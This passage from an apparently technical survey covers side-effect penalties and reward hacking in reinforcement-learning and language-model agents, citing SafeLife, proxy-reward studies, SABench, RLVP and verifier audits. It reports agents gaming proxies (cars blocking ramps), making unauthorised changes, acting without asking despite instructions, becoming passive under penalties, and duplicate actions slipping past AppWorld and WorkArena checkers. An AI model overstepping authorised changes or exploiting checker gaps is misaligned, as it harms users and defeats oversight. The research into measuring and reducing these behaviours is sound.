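Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi gives the example of a person who approves everything, including actions that make matters worse. To prove that people benefit on average, the paper assumes that the person switches the assistant off whenever continuing has the lower expected value, and that switching it off isn't harmful on average.

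### What the impact term adds below deference

In the single-step proof, the assistant has already committed to waiting and telling the truth by the time the impact term matters, so the term can only affect which true message it sends. Deference already stops the assistant from breaking a vase without permission, and the impact term doesn't stop it from breaking the vase if the person approves a plan that does so.

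It can, however, affect whether the person approves. Suppose the assistant asks to make an omelette, and being switched off would leave all the auxiliary scores unchanged. If the person approves, the assistant breaks eggs and incurs a penalty that by design outweighs any task reward. The assistant therefore prefers whichever true message is most likely to make the person refuse. Nayebi's proof avoids this case by assuming that some true message always brings the penalty to zero, but that assumption rarely holds for a task whose purpose is to change something. With an ordinary weighted sum, the assistant would accept the penalty for breaking eggs if the reward for the omelette were large enough.

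The impact term could still serve as a backup if the assistant learned deference badly, though the failure bound doesn't account for this. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a high impact penalty as a sign that it should ask the designer before going ahead, instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. This would fit an assistant that waits for approval.

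## Tests in larger environments and with language-model agents

Most of the experiments so far used gridworlds small enough for the agent to store a value for every state. In larger worlds, the penalty is harder to compute and side effects are harder to recognise. In 2020, researchers tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in a world with billions of states. The 2026 tests involve language models that send emails, edit records and run commands. Most of these tests replace the baseline with a list of what the agent may or may not do.

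### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) turns Conway's Game of Life into a test for side effects. Each cell of a large grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. The agent moves around the grid, creates or destroys living cells next to it, and earns reward for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the task reward. Many of them are fragile, and a small disturbance can spread. Some levels have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

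Wainwright and Eckersley score an episode against the inaction baseline, which here is the same level left alone for the same number of steps. Small differences grow quickly in the Game of Life, so comparing two single states could mostly measure chance. They therefore let both worlds run for another 1,000 steps and record how often each square holds a green cell. The score is the smallest total change needed to turn one set of frequencies into the other. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, moving it five squares counts as about 0.76, and a cell with no counterpart counts as 1. They use this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells in particular.

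Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents with AUP on these levels. The original method gave every state a random reward for each auxiliary goal, but an agent would need far too much experience to learn such goals in a world this large. They used a single learned goal instead:

- For 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random. An autoencoder, which is a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, learns to summarise each view of the grid as one number. This number becomes the auxiliary reward.
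- For the next million steps, a second network learns the Q-values for that reward.
- For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. The second network stays fixed while β rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

This procedure gives the agent no information that green cells matter. The penalty compares each action with a no-op and doesn't use inaction rollouts, so it covers delayed effects only as far as the second network has learned to predict them. The table compares the penalised agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

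| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% of the unpenalised agent's | 39% |

A third agent lost reward for every cell that differed from the starting state. It earned less than the AUP agent on all four tasks, but caused fewer side effects on the two middle tasks, where nothing changes at random. Near spawners, it usually earned nothing and wandered, as one would expect from a starting-state baseline in a world that changes by itself.

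AUP is more lenient towards changes that the agent can reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can certainly get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, and auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, its optimal value for any auxiliary goal differs between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.97, the value used in these experiments, this limit is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo and 4.7 for one that takes five. An irreversible change can make a difference of up to 33.

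The higher task reward near spawners is consistent with the earlier result that a penalty can't raise the task reward of an optimal policy, because the unpenalised agent was still learning and hadn't found an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty acted as a shaping reward and sped up learning. The experiment therefore measures both how well agents learn with the penalty and what the penalty makes optimal.

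The size of the benefit is uncertain. In separate runs on the first task, the penalised agent earned 98% of the unpenalised agent's reward and caused just over half of the unpenalised agent's side effects, whereas in the main experiment it caused 28% of them. Results varied with the randomly generated levels. The agent was more cautious with β at 0.5 than at 0.1, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues had no explanation for why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the reverse of the result in small gridworlds.

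Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that AUP, relative reachability and the future task reward all need a period of learning before they can prevent side effects. In SafeLife this period lasted 1.1 million steps, and a robot could do serious damage in that time. If it learned in a simulator instead, its learning might not carry over to the real world. Schimpf and Fluri also argue that errors accumulate when an agent simulates a world it can't fully observe. This affects the future task reward most, because its baseline runs from the start of the episode. They don't test these arguments with experiments. The SafeLife agent avoided part of the problem by learning its Q-values from experience rather than simulating.

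### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalise an agent for behaving differently from a reference policy. A designer who wants shorter commutes might reward self-driving cars for raising average traffic speed, since higher speeds go with shorter commutes among human drivers. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the ramps onto a highway, which let traffic on the highway move freely while the cars on the ramps were stuck.

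Average speed is a proxy reward here, a stand-in for the true reward that the designer can't write down. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the two have a positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. Let μ(s, a) be the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, and μ₀(s, a) the same share for the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ { μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a) }² / μ₀(s, a)

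This is large when the agent often does things that the reference policy rarely does. Let g be the agent's gain over the reference policy in proxy reward and g∗ its gain in true reward, both per step and in standard deviations. Then

g∗ ≥ (1/ρ) { g − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) }

The proof standardises both rewards and subtracts ρ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of behaviour of size χ² can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − ρ²) χ²), so any further gain in the proxy has to come from the true reward. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the limit is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A proxy gain of 0.4 therefore implies a true gain of at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.125, but if the proxy gain is only 0.2, the true reward may have fallen.

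The right-hand side of the bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises it never does worse than the reference policy. But it may not do better. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an MDP in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side never rises above zero. The correct penalty weight also depends on ρ, which the designer can't calculate without some information about the true reward.

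Language-model training commonly uses a penalty on action probabilities rather than on the time spent in states. The two are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but can differ greatly over many steps. Suppose one action permanently breaks a vase, and the agent's probability of taking it at each step rises from 0.1% to 1%. With γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time with a broken vase rises from 9% to 50%, although the action probabilities have barely changed. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

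The table gives the true reward under both kinds of penalty in five environments. Each value is the median across five seeds, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
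| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | – |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

These results use the best weight for each penalty, and finding that weight requires the true reward. The penalty on states and actions also seemed to work over a wider range of weights, which matters more to a designer who has to guess the weight.

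This penalty compares one pattern of behaviour with another, whereas an impact penalty compares the state of the world with a baseline state. An agent therefore loses reward for entering an unusual state even if it changes nothing there. If the reference policy often breaks vases, the agent can break them at the same rate without a penalty. A policy of doing nothing can't serve as the reference, because the divergence is infinite as soon as the agent takes any other action.

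The mathematics also differs, because the divergence depends on the whole policy. No fixed penalty c(s, a) can express it, so the penalised Bellman equation doesn't apply. But each policy still has a total proxy reward and a total divergence, so the optimal value remains convex in β, and increasing β never increases the optimal policy's divergence.

Some desirable policies still cannot be selected by any weight. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looks for weights that rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe reference policy and one that exploits the proxy. The weight has to be high enough to rank the exploit below the good policy, but low enough to keep the good policy above the reference. For one type of agent, such a weight existed on all ten seeds in one gridworld and on none in three others. For another type, it existed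 on 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds across the four gridworlds.

### Unauthorised changes by office agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, specifying the tool, the action, the item and the fields the agent may change. The agent may also mark a message as read if it has replied to, forwarded or otherwise dealt with that message. Any other change counts as a side effect.

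A program extracts every successful change from the record of the agent's actions, repeats those changes on the starting data and checks whether the result meets the goal. It separately compares each change with the list. In one task, a user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a slow service. The list contains only the reply, but four of the 11 models also commented on an open support ticket about the same complaint. The comments didn't affect whether they met the goal but counted as side effects.

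In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but Alice has sent two with the same subject. The list is then empty, and the agent should ask which email the user means before it changes anything.

The models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Among runs that met the goal, the figure was 12.8%, but this includes every run on the ambiguous tasks, which have no goal conditions and so count as successes automatically. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. On the ambiguous tasks, the models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, although they were instructed to ask. Newer versions of these models have since been released.

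Models that completed about the same share of tasks could differ widely in side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but their rates of unauthorised changes were 23.9% and 7.5%. Side effects were about twice as common when items were linked (such as meetings in a series or tickets about the same customer) as when items were separate or only involved outside recipients.

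These rates depend on how strict the list is. If only changes visible outside the workspace count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%, though the large differences between models remain. Three people judged 106 changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, which matched the program's verdict on 72 of those. SABench counts unauthorised changes without weighing their harm, so a stray internal comment counts as much as an email to the wrong customer.

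Instructions alone can reduce side effects, but they can also make agents less likely to complete the task. In a test on 115 of the tasks, the researchers told three models to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the workspace or changing an item that the user hadn't named. For GPT-5.4, the share of runs with unauthorised changes fell from 18.3% to 5.2%, and the share that met the goal fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. The other two models showed a similar trade-off.

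### Training agents with penalties for breaking rules

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trains agents with a reward for the outcome and a penalty for each action that breaks a rule. A program detects violations by checking each action and the state before it. The paper considers agents that make phone calls for people. Such an agent may get better results by calling outside business hours or skipping a bank's security check, so a reward for results alone won't teach it to follow the rules.

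The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group average. If every attempt fails, all get the same outcome reward and the model learns nothing, unless the penalty makes their scores differ. Suppose four attempts fail and get an outcome reward of 0, but two of them also delete an important file and receive a penalty of 1. The average is −0.5, so the two attempts that kept the file score 0.5 above it, and the model learns not to delete the file.

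Li and Shi give four rules for designing the penalty:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check. A penalty for lack of progress is a mistake, because an agent that takes no steps takes no unproductive ones.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main incentive, and never train on the penalty alone.
- Reward the correct action as well, such as completing the security check before asking about an account.
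- Make sure the model sometimes takes the correct action early in training, with scripted demonstrations if necessary, and choose a target that it can't game.

The second rule is based on a theorem-proving experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model. The model received a penalty for each step that produced an error and no reward for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero on all three seeds. This matches the theory, since a penalty without a task reward makes doing nothing optimal. When Li and Shi added a credit for good steps, only one of the three runs recovered.

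The penalty worked much better with an outcome reward. In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained on outcomes alone broke a rule in nearly every episode, while agents trained with the full method almost never did and still completed most tasks. On TerminalBench, where agents run real commands in isolated containers, the penalty reduced destructive actions from 3.7 per episode to 0.66. The agents also ran about three times as many productive commands, so they hadn't become passive. But the model solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so this test doesn't show how the method affects an agent that usually succeeds.

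The choice of rules also matters. In an airline customer-service benchmark, general rules such as confirming before each call led the agent to avoid the calls entirely. Rules taken from the airline's own policy did not cause this problem, but they never did better than the outcome reward alone. They could specify which changes the airline permits, but not which of those changes a particular customer wanted.

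Li and Shi also tried using the model itself to judge whether it had broken a rule. On a customer-service task, this judge caught every violation but raised some false alarms. Agents trained on its judgments committed about 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks. Agents trained with a program as the judge committed 0.38 violations per episode and completed a third of the tasks.

### What automatic checkers miss

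The quality of an outcome reward depends on the program that checks the outcome. Abrich (2026) examined the checkers of two benchmarks for language-model agents in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses forms and catalogues in business software. Abrich introduced a mistake into correct solutions and confirmed it by inspecting the saved data separately before looking at the checker's verdict.

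The checkers rejected 252 of 261 runs with a missing step or a wrong value, and the other nine were harmless because the default value happened to be correct. They were less reliable when the agent did the task and also changed something else. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for dinner. The checker compares each request with the coworker's share but doesn't count the requests, so it accepted a run that charged one person twice. Duplicates passed in all six tasks built from the dinner template and a song-queue template. Adding a count to each checker fixed the problem.

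WorkArena's checker is meant to detect changes to fields that the task didn't mention. A script in the web page records these changes, but submitting the form loads a new page and can erase the record. When the checker ran only after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which an extra field was filled in. When it ran after every entry, it caught some of these changes but missed all eight cases in which the agent's last entry was in an extra text field or a field that links to another record.

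These gaps affect training as well as benchmark scores. Three training methods, including the ProCredit method of Ma and colleagues, use 90 AppWorld tasks, three of which are versions of the dinner task. All three methods would give the duplicate request the maximum reward, so training would neither encourage nor correct duplicates. In AppWorld's published runs, agents repeated a payment request in 29 of 249 relevant cases, but all 29 runs failed, so none benefited from the gap.

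Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checkers' code, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how common they are. Abrich also didn't train an agent to see whether it would learn to exploit them.

### Baselines and lists of allowed changes

SafeLife uses two counterfactual baselines, stepwise inaction for the training penalty and inaction for the score. Laidlaw and colleagues use a reference policy. SABench uses a list of allowed changes, and RLVP uses a list of forbidden actions. The AppWorld and WorkArena checkers list the changes a task requires and test for some other changes. None of these studies trains a language-model agent against a counterfactual baseline.

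A list makes the theory simpler. Li and Shi's penalty depends only on the state and the action, so it fits the charge c(s, a) in the penalised Bellman equation. The state may need to record facts such as an earlier refusal, but it doesn't need to include a counterfactual world. A list also removes the interference problem, because changes made by other people don't count against the agent. However, if an agent cancels the wrong meeting and then recreates it, SABench counts two unauthorised changes, so a penalty built on its list would give the agent no reason to repair its mistake.

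A list of allowed changes also makes the weight easier to choose. If the list permits breaking eggs, the agent can make an omelette without a penalty at any weight. Suppose success gives a reward of 1, each unauthorised change subtracts β from the reward, and the agent can complete the task using only allowed changes. Any β above 1 then outweighs the reward for success, so unauthorised changes are not worthwhile, and raising β further never makes doing nothing optimal. The agent may still learn to do nothing if it rarely succeeds early in training, so Li and Shi use demonstrations.

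A list of forbidden actions covers only the side effects its author thought of, which was the original difficulty with penalising one kind of vase at a time. A list of allowed changes penalises every change not on it, including unforeseen ones, but someone has to write a list for each task and may omit a change the user would have accepted. The penalty also applies only to changes the agent makes itself, so an authorised email that leads its recipient to cancel a contract would not be penalised.

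Abrich suggests comparing all the saved data with the expected result and penalizing the difference. The baseline would then be the state after a correct solution, with the eggs already broken, instead of the state after inaction. The designer would have to ignore details that can legitimately vary, such as timestamps, and allow for tasks with several correct results. This is feasible in software that records every change and can return to its starting state. A robot in a kitchen has no such record, so its designer would still have to decide what to measure and what to compare it with.
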